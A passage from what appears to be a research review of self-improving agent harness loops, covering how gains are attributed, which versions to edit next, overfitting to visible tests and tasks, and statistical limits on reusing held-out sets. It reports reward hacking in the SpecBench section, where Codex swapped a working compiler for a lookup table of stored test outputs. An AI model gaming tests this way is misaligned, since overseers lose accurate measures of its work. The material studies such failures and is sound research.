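The HyperAgents results look like redundancy rather than the conflict in the example above. On Codex, one group inserts guidance on banking procedures into each task, and the other installs a skill with similar guidance. Either one alone produces the full gain. Someone who removed one group at a time would conclude that both were useless, but removing both would lower the score by more than 6 points. Neither of these two intervals would exclude zero after a correction for testing four cases, though two such results out of four are unlikely to be chance.

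On Terminal-Bench 2, the groups of edits tested in isolation were only selected parts of each final agent. HyperAgents' Codex agent scored 72.6%, compared with 69.9% for the starting agent and 69.1% and 68.0% for the two isolated groups. Wang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the edits help only in combination, but edits outside the two groups could also explain the gain.

As a control, the starting agents received a short generic reminder, such as to inspect the available tools and verify the result. Fifteen of the sixteen isolated groups beat this control, but only eleven beat the unchanged agent. The reminder lowered one starting agent's score by 4.2 points, which made the control easier to beat for that agent.

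Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the components of their best agent separately in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, the paper that introduced AHE. The agent scored 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2, 7.3 points above its starting version. Added alone, the new long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 points, the new tools by 3.3, and the new middleware (code that runs between the model's steps) by 2.2, while the new system prompt lowered it by 2.3. These four changes sum to 8.8 points, and the 1.5-point difference from the full agent's gain is well within the noise. Lin and colleagues conclude that the components interact, but they base this on the three gains alone, which sum to 11.1 points, and leave out the prompt's loss.

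The results on the 30 hardest tasks are more suggestive. The agent with only the new memory solved 63.3% of them, compared with 53.3% for the complete agent. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap: the memory, middleware and prompt all lead the agent to run similar final checks, which use up its turns on long tasks. That would be a real conflict between the components, but the evidence comes from a small set of tasks.

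A gain may also have little to do with the design of any edit. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) compares an evolved agent with two controls. One is the original agent with more computation per task, since many evolved agents simply try longer. If it does as well as the evolved agent, the search was unnecessary. The other is a copy of the evolved agent from which an auditing agent has removed mechanisms that overfit to the search tasks. Some overfitting can remain in this copy, because the auditor removes only mechanisms that it detects and can disable without affecting other parts.

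### Good scorers and good parents

A loop also needs a rule for selecting which version to edit next, and most loops select the highest scorer. To test this choice, Wang and colleagues put the four methods' final agents into a pool of parents for each combination of benchmark and harness. The same A-Evolve procedure then produced three new versions of each parent, 48 in all. They defined a parent's productivity as the average score of its three children minus its own score, measured with eight runs on test tasks.

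The top scorer was not the most productive parent in any of the four pools. The selection rules of HyperAgents, A-Evolve and GEPA, which used scores from other tasks, picked the most productive parent 17.5% and 8.8% of the time on τ³-Banking. A random choice there would be right 25% of the time. On Terminal-Bench 2, the rules picked the most productive parent 59.5% and 55.7% of the time.

The four-out-of-four result is weaker than it sounds, because random picks would miss the most productive parent in all four pools 32% of the time. The definition of productivity also puts the top scorer at a disadvantage. It subtracts the parent's score from its children's average, so a parent with a lucky score looks unproductive even if its children are as good as any others. A strong parent also has less room to improve. For a loop meant to produce the best final agent, the children's own scores matter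 more than their gain over the parent. On τ³-Banking with MiniSWE, even the most productive parent's children scored on average 2 points lower than the parent.

Strict acceptance rules can remove useful parents before a loop can edit them. Wang and colleagues took four versions from each of the sixteen runs and replayed the acceptance decisions under two rules. The first was the method's original rule, which for three of the four methods accepts any version that completes its evaluation. The second required a higher average than the incumbent's and a mean loss of at most 0.05 per task, using two runs on 19 or 20 tasks. They then identified the best of the four versions using separate tasks, with eight runs each.

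The original rules kept the best version in fifteen of sixteen cases, and the strict rule kept it in six. In three of those six, the best version was the unedited starting agent, which the replay always keeps. When an edited version was best, the strict rule discarded it in ten of thirteen cases.

Much of this is probably noise. With 20 tasks, the limit allows a total loss of one task. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of six of them, an exact copy of it would lose 1.1 tasks on average by luck. Keeping every version wouldn't solve this either, because the loop would still have to find the best one. A random pick from the kept versions would have been the best one 30% of the time under the original rules and 28% under the strict rule.

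Wang and colleagues used their findings to revise A-Evolve into Audit-Guided Evolution (AGE). AGE breaks ties between parents in favour of the one with fewer regressions, bases its diagnoses on logged behaviour, prompts the proposer for one coherent change at a time, and accepts a new version with an equal score if it is cheaper. In their own test, AGE had the highest reliability in all four settings, beating A-Evolve by 3.8 to 10.0 points and the best other method by 0.9 to 1.6. Each result comes from one run, and Wang and colleagues designed AGE after studying results on the same benchmarks, including the test tasks. AGE also changes four parts of the loop at once, so the comparison can't isolate which changes helped.

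### Credit from descendants

According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), key innovations in the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) came through lower-scoring intermediate versions. But DGM favours high-scoring versions when it selects parents. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a version by its descendants instead.

Their system, HGM, borrows the biological term clade for a version together with all its descendants. It estimates how promising a version is by pooling every test result in its clade:

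estimate = successes in the clade / (successes + failures in the clade).

Suppose version X solved 6 of 10 tasks and its children solved 12 of 30, while version Y solved 4 of 10 and its children 18 of 30. X scored higher than Y, but X's clade (X and its children) solved 18 of 40, or 45%, while Y's solved 22 of 40, or 55%, so HGM would usually edit Y next.

HGM chooses which version to edit partly at random. For a clade with s successes and f failures, it draws a number from the distribution Beta(k(1 + s), k(1 + f)), then edits the version with the highest draw. Draws for clades with few results vary widely, so these clades are occasionally selected. The factor k is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it grows during the search and makes the draws less random.

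HGM also tests versions one task at a time and can stop testing a poor one early. It chooses which version to test next by a similar random draw, based on each version's own results. It adds a new version only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of versions. With 800 tests, that allows about 55 versions, with an average of 15 tests each. DGM normally uses 60 tests per version, so 800 tests would cover only 13 versions.

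Wang, Piękos and colleagues measured the mismatch between scores and later progress by correlating each version's estimate with the best score among its descendants. The correlation for DGM, which uses the version's own score, was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. It was 0.44 and 0.27 for the self-improving coding agent of Robeyns and colleagues, and 0.78 and 0.63 for HGM's clade estimate. The researchers left out the version's own results and the branch that contained the best descendant to avoid circularity.

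Noise in either score weakens a correlation, so these figures could be low even if true quality predicted progress well. They therefore don't prove that high-scoring versions make poor parents. Each method's figure also comes from its own search. HGM generates more descendants for clades that do well, and the best of many scores tends to be higher than the best of a few, which helps to raise HGM's correlation. Until a new version has children, its clade consists only of its own results, so the clade estimate isn't a forecast for that version.

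After 800 tests, HGM's best agent solved 56.7% of the SWE-bench tasks and 30.5% of the Polyglot tasks, compared with 53.3% and 27.1% for DGM. Each lead is two tasks. HGM used less than half of DGM's processor time on SWE-bench and about a seventh on Polyglot, but it also runs many steps in parallel, so the savings can't all be attributed to the clade estimate. A longer run with 8,000 tests is better evidence that the search finds real improvements. It raised the success rate from 34.8% to 40.1% on SWE-bench tasks that the search hadn't used.

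HGM's name refers to a theorem about Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The theorem concerns the expected quality of the best agent that a clade will contain when the search ends, assuming the search can recognise that agent:

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′) over all a′ in the clade of a],

where U is true quality. A machine that knew this value exactly could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, under several assumptions. Only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable under identical conditions, the machine knows the utility function and its remaining budget, proofs cost nothing, and every rewrite costs one unit. The proof is short because, in this setting, CMP is by definition the expected outcome of choosing a version.

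The theorem doesn't cover the estimate that HGM uses, which is an average over existing descendants. If all descendants are tested equally often, two with success rates of 90% and 10% give the same average as two at 50%, even though the first pair includes a much better agent. HGM partly corrects for this by testing strong agents more often.

A clade's success rate also can't identify the edit responsible for it. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) keeps HGM's way of choosing parents but gives the proposer logs to compare, either from one agent on two tasks or from two agents of different lineages on the same task. If one of the two agents succeeded, the difference between their logs may show what the other lacks. The paper proves that such comparisons make a successful repair more likely in a model where an agent has a list of features that are each right or wrong. In that model,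 correcting a feature never makes the agent worse, so edits like A and B above can't exist.

### A prediction for every edit

In AHE, the method of Lin and colleagues, the proposer records the failure that prompted each edit, the suspected cause, the tasks the edit should fix and the tasks it might break before the edit is tested. The loop then runs the new version twice on each of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, compares the predictions with the changes in results, and reverts ineffective edits file by file.

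Lin and colleagues measured the accuracy of these predictions over nine rounds.

| | Predictions that came true | Actual changes predicted | Same two figures for random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 33.7% | 51.4% | 6.5% and 10.6% |
| Regressions | 11.8% | 11.1% | 5.6% and 5.4% |

They conclude that the proposer can predict what its edits will fix about five times as accurately as guessing, but can barely predict what they will break. The advantage on fixes is smaller than this suggests, because the random guesses appear to cover all 89 tasks, including those that already succeed and so can't be fixed. There were about six fixes per round. If around 30 tasks had failures to fix, random guesses among those would be right about 19% of the time. The proposer was right 33.7% of the time, which is better but less than twice as accurate.

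The proposer predicted 43 regressions, and five occurred. Random guesses would have got two or three right, so there is little evidence of foresight. Another 40 regressions occurred that the proposer had not predicted. Some of these regressions, and some of the fixes, were probably noise that no proposer could predict. Rerunning the unchanged agent would show how many predictions come true without the edit.

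Edits from the same round can also share a prediction. In round 5, the proposer added a rule to the prompt against deleting finished work, and a guard in the command tool that blocks such deletions. It listed the same four tasks in its predictions for both edits. One task, which requires rendering an image, went from no successes in two attempts to two. Comparing predictions with results can't show which edit caused this gain, but the logs show it was the guard. In both successful attempts, the agent produced the correct image and then tried to delete it, and the guard stopped the command.

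A useful edit can also get no credit. An earlier prompt edit added eight general rules for finishing a task. Before this edit, the agent had solved a database recovery task in one of two attempts. It then solved the task in all 18 attempts over the next nine rounds. The proposer had not listed this task among its predicted fixes.

### Getting more from the same number of tests

Some of these methods get more information from the same number of tests, though none makes a single test less noisy. HGM pools the results of a version and its descendants, which together form a clade. If a version and its three children have 15 tests each and solve about half of them, the standard error falls from 12.9 points for one version to 6.5 for the clade, but the pooled estimate describes an average of four different agents. That may be good enough for choosing a parent, but the final agent still needs enough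 tests of its own. HGM therefore returns the version with the best cautious estimate from its own results, which keeps a version from being selected because of a short lucky streak. Early results in HGM are also biased because easy tasks finish sooner. Many versions solved their first ten tasks and then did much worse, and the bias faded only after about 50 tests.

If the proposer predicts which tasks an edit will fix, the loop can test the edit on those tasks alone. Suppose an edit completely fixes three tasks that the agent used to solve 20% of the time. The average over 89 tasks rises by only 2.7 points, which is too small to distinguish from noise with two attempts per task. But if the proposer named those three tasks in advance, six successes in six attempts would be very strong evidence that the edit helped, because the probability of that result without the edit is about 1 in 16,000.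 If the agent's true success rate was 50% and its earlier failures were bad luck, the probability would be 1 in 64, so the loop must also measure the old version reliably. Finding unexpected regressions still takes repeated runs on all the tasks, because they can occur on any of them.

Controlled comparisons of separate edits are the most direct way to trace a gain, and the most expensive. Testing the sixteen partial agents in *Beneath the Surface* took 11,904 runs. The starting and final agents cost $0.64 to $1.11 per run, so at those rates the tests would have cost roughly $8,000 to $13,000, compared with about $9,200 for all eight searches that had produced the agents.

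## Overfitting to the tasks and tests the loop can see

Even when a controlled comparison shows that an edit raised the score on certain tasks, the edit may fit only the material the loop used and not help with other work. This overfitting can happen at three levels.

An agent can overfit its code to the visible tests of a single task. In one experiment, the coding agent Codex was supposed to write a C compiler but instead built a table of the correct outputs for the test programs it could see. New tests of the same task reveal this kind of overfitting.

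A harness can overfit to the tasks used to improve it. When the prompt optimizer GEPA worked on 12 tasks, the prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, and most of the new text was lessons about individual tasks. Testing on new tasks from the same benchmark reveals this kind of overfitting.

An improvement method can fit the style of one benchmark. Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026) tested Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method that lets an agent keep and edit notes as it works. On the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld, it scored 70.7%, compared with 64.6% for a plain agent. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it scored 0.14, compared with 0.43 for the plain agent. This could happen even if nobody tuned the method to ALFWorld, and a researcher who tested it only there would have recommended it for general use, because the problem shows up only on a different benchmark.

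### Code fitted to the visible tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the first kind of overfitting on 30 programming tasks. The smallest is a parser for the JSON data format, with about 1,500 lines in the reference solution, and the largest is an operating system kernel with about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. The held-out tests check the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test does all three in one query. The measure is

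gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

In about 2,000 runs with several models, agents passed nearly all the visible tests on most tasks, but their scores on held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code scored on average between 43 and 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones under each of three search strategies. This gap was larger for weaker models than for stronger ones, although their visible scores were about the same.

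The gap also widened on longer tasks. Its 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

A search can make a program worse by selecting for visible test scores. In one run, Codex wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the run, it put the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its new "compiler" recognised each test program and printed the stored answer, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search discarded the real compiler because the table scored higher on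 the visible tests.

Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the parts didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table.

A positive gap can appear without reward hacking because combined tests are harder, so Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating any positive gap as reward hacking. If each feature of an honest program works 95% of the time, and failures are independent, a test that needs four features will pass about 81% of the time (0.95⁴), which gives a gap of 14 points without any fitting to the visible tests. Larger programs have more features that can interact, so part of the gap's growth with program size could have the same cause.

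A case in the same paper supports this reading. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler under human supervision, using a different collection of tests. The compiler still had a gap of 14.5 points on the SpecBench tests. Those tests had played no part in its development, so the gap can't have come from fitting them. Almost all the compiler's failures were on invalid programs, which it accepted when it should have rejected them. The collection used in its development contained only valid programs, so it couldn't have revealed this fault.

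Adding combined tests to the visible set had mixed effects. On an SQL database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, a change of only about three of the task's 11 held-out tests. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points.

Longer searches did not reliably close the gap either. In an earlier study by the same team, printed as an appendix, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The agents saw only how fast each program ran in isolation, and the researchers then measured the speed of a full training run that used it. Judged by isolated speed alone, the agents would have appeared to make steady progress, but the share of programs that were faster in isolation and did not speed up training rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Some of these programs may be sound, because a faster part makes little difference if training spends little time on it.

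### A harness tested on new tasks

Most papers on harness improvement report results on the same benchmark tasks they use for the search. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, instead divided the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected edition of the command-line benchmark, into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. They used AHE as the improvement method and switched off the part that looks for existing harnesses elsewhere, so any gain had to come from the search itself.

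| Model | Starting harness, 34 test tasks | Evolved harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% | −1.4 |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% | 0.0 |

Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that AHE overfits severely to its search tasks. The average gain of 0.0 points doesn't establish this, because AHE had hardly any gain on the search tasks to lose. In a separate experiment that used all 89 tasks for both search and scoring, the single-attempt success rate rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. The search may have found very little improvement in its five rounds.

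AHE's edits are also weak evidence of overfitting, because they were mostly general rules, such as to produce a result early and to copy fragile files before changing them. The clearest examples of memorised facts, such as the exact version of a program to install or the right columns of a dataset, come from a different method in the paper, which rewrites the harness separately for each task.

The test was small, too. Each model attempted the 34 tasks twice with each harness, so the average change rests on 204 runs per harness. If each run were a coin toss, the standard error of that change would be about 5 points. Real tasks are less noisy than coin tosses, but even with 40% less noise, the 95% interval would be about 6 points either way. The results would therefore fit a true gain or loss of 5 points.

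### Five attempts or a better harness

A loop that evaluates five versions of a harness on every task also makes five attempts at every task. Someone could spend the same five attempts without changing the harness at all, and earlier papers had not checked whether that works as well. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared several ways to use them:

- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts with the original harness.
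- Sequential refinement also keeps the harness fixed, but each attempt can draw on a summary of the previous one.
- Harness evolution runs AHE, which revises one shared harness after each round.
- Harness scaling revises the harness separately for each task after each attempt.

In one version of the experiment, every method could use the benchmark's own tests to get feedback and to pick its final answer. The table shows averages over three models.

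| Method | Success rate | Tasks solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 67.6% | – |
| Parallel sampling | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 75.5% | 85.6% |

The success rates of 82.0% for parallel sampling and 69.7% for harness evolution measure different things. Parallel sampling submits whichever of its five attempts passes the tests, so its success rate is its coverage, the share of tasks solved at least once. The figure for harness evolution is the success rate of a single attempt. Comparing coverage is fairer, and it reduces parallel sampling's average lead to 3 points. Most of that lead came from the smallest model, and with GPT-5.4, harness evolution was ahead, by 89.3% to 87.1%.

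The result still shows that a loop can appear to solve many more tasks just by trying them repeatedly. Without access to the tests, the model had to judge its own attempts. Parallel sampling then reached 72.3%, while harness evolution reached 67.4%, slightly below the 68.2% of a single attempt with the original harness. With twice the budget, tested only with Claude Opus 4.6, harness evolution scored 63.0% on new tasks, compared with 63.3% for the starting harness.

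The better method depends on whether there will be new tasks to solve. If the aim is to solve these 89 tasks once, repeated attempts are the natural choice. For 1,000 future tasks, parallel sampling needs 5,000 runs and a way to recognise the right answer each time. A harness that took 445 runs to develop needs only 1,000 more, with no tests. But that advantage exists only if the improvement carries over to new tasks, and this study did not find that it does.

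### Learning a single game

The same paper reports large gains on long games. In ARC-AGI-3, a collection of visual games, the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score is higher if it finishes levels in few actions compared with a human. Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave agents up to 2,000 actions in each of 25 games. One agent had a fixed harness, and another could write its own notes, skills and tools during play. The second agent's average score was higher than the first's with both models tested, at 77.5 compared with 43.3 for Claude Opus 4.8, and 38.2 compared with 21.1 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

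With Claude, the agent that could change its harness scored higher in 19 games, lower in four and the same in two. Chance would produce such a split about once in 800 tries, so the difference is unlikely to be noise. Notes alone raised Claude's average to 59.3, and skills and tools added the rest of the gain. With only notes, GPT-5.6 Terra misread the symbols on the screen in one game and cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it wrote one to compare the symbols pixel by pixel and finished all six levels in 256 actions.

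The gains were smaller on five games and simulators from another benchmark, EdgeBench, where each agent had 12 hours per game. The average score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. The ARC-AGI-3 budgets were equal only in the number of game actions, which didn't include the roughly 130 times per game that Claude ran its own tools.

These results don't contradict the null result on Terminal-Bench, because they support a different claim. In the games, the agent changes its harness for one game and is scored on that game, so a tool that recognises only that game's symbols counts as a success. Showing transfer would require freezing the harness and running it on games not used to develop it. The later levels of a game test transfer a little, since a tool written on level two has to work on level five, but the levels largely share rules and symbols.

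### Studies that found gains on new tasks

In *Beneath the Surface*, the study of sixteen improved agents, Wang and colleagues also held out test tasks from the search, 27 on the banking benchmark and 20 on Terminal-Bench 2. Reliability on these tasks rose for ten of the sixteen agents. That count alone is weak evidence of improvement, because sixteen fair coin tosses give ten or more heads 23% of the time.

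The paper reports how much each group of tasks contributed to the gain on the whole benchmark, so the figures here are rescaled to show the change within each group. On the test tasks, the sixteen agents gained about 1.6 points on average, and almost all of this came from two of the four methods, AHE and HyperAgents. Their eight agents gained about 5.6 points on the search tasks and 3.5 on the test tasks, so well over half of the gain carried over. The agents from A-Evolve and GEPA gained nothing on average on either set, which indicates a failure to improve rather than overfitting.

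In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a much larger test set. They drew 50 tasks at random from the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of real software problems, and kept the other 450 for the final test. Their HarnessCompass method and AHE both started with a harness with a short prompt and a single tool for running commands.

| Harness | Rounds | 50 search tasks | 450 new tasks |
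|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 0 | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| AHE | 20 | 63.0% | 54.7% |
| HarnessCompass | 5 | 66.0% | 60.4% |

About a third of AHE's gain carried over to the new tasks, compared with nearly three-quarters of HarnessCompass's. HarnessCompass's 8.8-point gain is more than two and a half standard errors, even by the coin-toss formula with one run per task, but AHE's 3.1-point gain could be noise. Each method appears to have run only once, so the difference between them is less certain than either gain.

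HarnessCompass tries to prevent overfitting by restricting what the proposer may write. An edit may not mention a particular task, test or file, and code may not react to words that appear only in certain tasks. Every rule must state when it applies, in terms the agent can check on a task it has never seen. With this ban alone, the loop reached 62.0% on the search tasks and 58.4% on the new ones in two rounds.

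The next step shows overfitting more directly. It added feedback from the agent, which described after each failure how the harness had got in its way. The score on the search tasks rose to 66.0%, but the score on the new tasks fell 2.6 points to 55.8%. That fall is within the noise, so it illustrates overfitting more than it proves it. A final component, which develops code and written guidance separately and then merges the useful edits, raised the score on the new tasks to 60.4%. The score on the 50 search tasks did not change, so it gave no sign that the final version was better than the one before.

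In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) asked whether a loop can keep improving an agent as new tasks arrive. They gave each of three methods 200 runs to improve an agent on 12 hard Terminal-Bench tasks, then tested the result on those 12 and 10 new ones. Each method then got another 200 runs to improve the agent on all 22. One method, RELAI-VCL, rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already do.

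| Method | 12 tasks after the first search | 22 tasks, before a second search | 22 tasks, after a second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

All three authors work at RELAI.ai, the company behind RELAI-VCL. They have published the agents, so others can repeat the tests. They conclude that gains build on each other only when the loop itself guards against regressions.

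The differences are too small to support that conclusion. Each agent attempted each of the 22 tasks twice, for a total of 44 runs. GEPA fell below the starting agent by one run, with 24 successes against 25, and RELAI-VCL led Meta-Harness by two runs before the second search. The 22 tasks also include the 12 from the first search, so the middle column is not a clean test of transfer. Subtracting the first column's successes gives the results for the 10 new tasks, with 20 runs per agent. On these, Meta-Harness succeeded 14 times, RELAI-VCL 13, the starting agent 10 and GEPA 7. Meta-Harness, which has no guard against regressions, therefore did at least as well on new tasks as RELAI-VCL, which has one.

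The main evidence that GEPA overfitted is its prompt, which contained details of the 12 search tasks and was 195 lines long after the second search. Meta-Harness instead made general repairs, such as a better way to detect when a command has finished, which should help on other tasks too.

### Moving to another benchmark

New tasks from the same benchmark share its format, tools and grader. Wang and colleagues therefore took the final agents from all eight banking searches, whether or not they had improved, and ran them on τ²-bench, which covers customer service for shops, airlines and telephone companies. They also ran the eight Terminal-Bench agents on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming jobs in existing codebases. They did not edit the agents further, and each agent attempted every task eight times.

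Reliability barely changed on average, rising 0.3 points on τ²-bench and falling 0.5 points on DeepSWE. On τ²-bench, coverage fell for seven of the eight agents, by at most 1.0 point. The starting agents already covered 96% to 98% of that benchmark, so there was almost no room to improve. On DeepSWE, coverage rose for seven of eight agents, by 1.8 to 8.0 points, or two to nine tasks.

All four agents built on the MiniSWE harness became more reliable on τ²-bench and less reliable on DeepSWE. The four comparisons on each benchmark use the same starting agent, so they are not independent evidence of a pattern. If the starting agent scored high on DeepSWE by chance, all four successors would look worse by comparison. Its DeepSWE score has a standard error of up to 1.4 points, and the four losses ranged from 0.2 to 2.3 points.

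Some gains do carry over to new models or benchmarks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues froze the harness they had developed with GPT-5.4 and gave it to Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose success rate on the 450 new tasks rose from 70.2% to 73.6%. This tested a new model on the same benchmark. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on four outside benchmarks from a loop that selected versions on three kinds of task at once.

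### Why the results differ

Three of these studies include AHE, so they can be compared with the method held roughly constant. The figures for *Beneath the Surface* are averages over two harnesses, rescaled as above.

| Study | Benchmark | Rounds | Gain on search tasks | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking the Evaluation* | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 5 | not reported for this split | 0 |
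| *Beneath the Surface* | Terminal-Bench 2 | 20 | about 5 | about 5 |
| *Beneath the Surface* | τ³-Banking | 20 | about 6 | about 5 |
| *Harness Compass* | SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 9 | 3 |

Noise could account for most of this spread. The zero in the first row is compatible with a true gain of 5 points, and the gains of about 5 points in the next two rows come from only 20 and 27 test tasks. Together, the four rows suggest that AHE has a modest real effect on new tasks, but the effect could also be negligible or fairly large.

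The length of the search is another possible explanation. In *Beneath the Surface*, the final AHE agents for Terminal-Bench came from rounds 18 and 20, so a search that stopped after five rounds would have missed them. However, the ten-round search with Claude Opus 4.6 found nothing either.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues favour headroom as the explanation. Current models already solve most Terminal-Bench tasks with a plain command-line tool, and the rest may be beyond the model whatever the harness. The games left far more room for improvement when they tested them, although that can change quickly. The fixed harness in the ARC-AGI-3 experiment comes from a system whose reported scores with the newer Claude Opus 5.0 are perfect on all 25 games. But headroom alone does not predict the gains, since a better harness can raise a low score only if the harness is what limits the agent. In *Beneath the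 Surface*, the starting agents succeeded on about 30% of banking runs and nearly 70% of Terminal-Bench runs, yet AHE's gains on new tasks were about the same for both.

The starting harness and the way the model runs probably also matter. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues turned off the model's extended reasoning, whereas the Terminal-Bench study ran its models at high reasoning effort. A rule such as "run the tests before finishing" helps more when the model would not otherwise run them. In *Beneath the Surface*, A-Evolve and GEPA did worse on new tasks in all four cases with Codex, where they could edit only the outer layer, but better in three of four cases with MiniSWE.

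New tasks can also vary in how closely they resemble the old ones. SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks from only twelve Python projects, and 231 of them come from the web framework Django. A random split puts many Django problems in both the search and held-out sets, so a better way to run Django's tests helps on both. Terminal-Bench tasks range from recovering a damaged database to assembling DNA sequences, and a lesson from one is often useless for another. HarnessCompass's 8.8-point gain is the most convincing held-out result in this group, but it shows only that the harness can handle new problems in familiar projects. Keeping all the tasks from a few projects out of the search would test whether the harness also helps in unfamiliar ones.

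## What repeated use does to a held-out test set

Hiding tasks from the proposer prevents overfitting to them only for a while. Suppose a loop accepts or rejects each candidate based on its score on 89 hidden tasks. The first candidate was made without any information from these tasks, so its score is noisy but unbiased. The second builds on whichever version scored better on them in the first comparison. By round 20, the tasks have influenced the artifact through many such decisions, although the proposer has never read one of them. The branch of statistics called adaptive data analysis studies this problem, in which each analysis depends on the results of earlier ones on the same data.

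In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish this dependence from picking the best of several candidates and from running many tests, which also cause false acceptances. Both problems would remain if every round had new tasks, and standard corrections deal with them. But those corrections assume that the candidates don't depend on the tasks, and reuse breaks that assumption. PACE, for example, guarantees its error rate only for each candidate separately, and ZayxShawn treats the effect of reuse over a whole run as an empirical question.

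### How much the decisions can reveal

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) limits the damage from repeated use by counting the possible histories of feedback. If the proposer learns only whether the loop accepted or rejected each candidate, k decisions allow at most 2^k histories. With the proposer's random choices fixed, each history leads to one next candidate. Someone could in principle list all these candidates before drawing the tasks, so none of them depends on the tasks.

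For any one of them, Hoeffding's inequality says that the score on n randomly drawn tasks is more than ε away from the true quality with a probability of at most 2e^(−2nε²). The chance that this happens to at least one of 2^k candidates is at most 2^k times as large. Setting this product equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √((k ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

The candidate that the loop actually reaches has a score within ε of its true quality with probability at least 1 − δ. For 89 tasks and δ = 0.05, ε is 14 points with no reuse and 31 points after 20 decisions.

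Accept-or-reject decisions reveal little about the test set if the loop rejects almost every candidate. Twenty decisions with at most two acceptances have only 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 possible histories, compared with about a million if any number of acceptances is possible. An exact score reveals more than a decision, because a score on 89 tasks can take 90 values and a decision only two. A list of the tasks that a candidate passed reveals still more, because it can take 2^89 values.

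| What the proposer has learned from the 89 tasks | Possible histories | Error bound (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 14 |
| 20 decisions, at most 2 acceptances | 211 | 23 |
| 100 decisions, at most 3 acceptances | about 167,000 | 30 |
| 20 decisions | 2^20 | 31 |
| 100 decisions | 2^100 | 64 |
| One list of passed tasks | 2^89 | 61 |
| 20 exact scores | 90^20 | 73 |

If the proposer reads full transcripts, counting is no help at all, since it can copy the answers.

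These figures are worst cases that cover even a proposer that turns every bit of feedback into a higher score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that does this in a competition with yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits many random lists of answers, keeps the lists that get at least half the answers right, and takes a majority vote on each question. The kept lists match the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages.

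The same thing can happen without an attacker. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples, and 10,000 random measurements of each example. The analyst kept measurements that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It was right on over 63% of the held-out examples, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A loop that collects many small rules, each scoring slightly higher on the held-out tasks, could produce an inflated score in the same way.

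### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, places a program between the analyst and the held-out data. In an agent loop it would work like this.

1. The program scores a candidate on the search tasks and on the held-out tasks.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds some random noise, it returns the search score. The proposer learns only that the two roughly agree.
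3. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out score with noise added and takes one unit from a budget B.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

Only overfitted candidates, whose gains don't carry over to the held-out tasks, therefore use up the budget. The noise limits how much the answers can depend on any single task. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, all the answers stay within a chosen distance τ of their true values until B candidates have overfitted. This guarantee can cover a number of candidates that grows exponentially with the number of held-out tasks.

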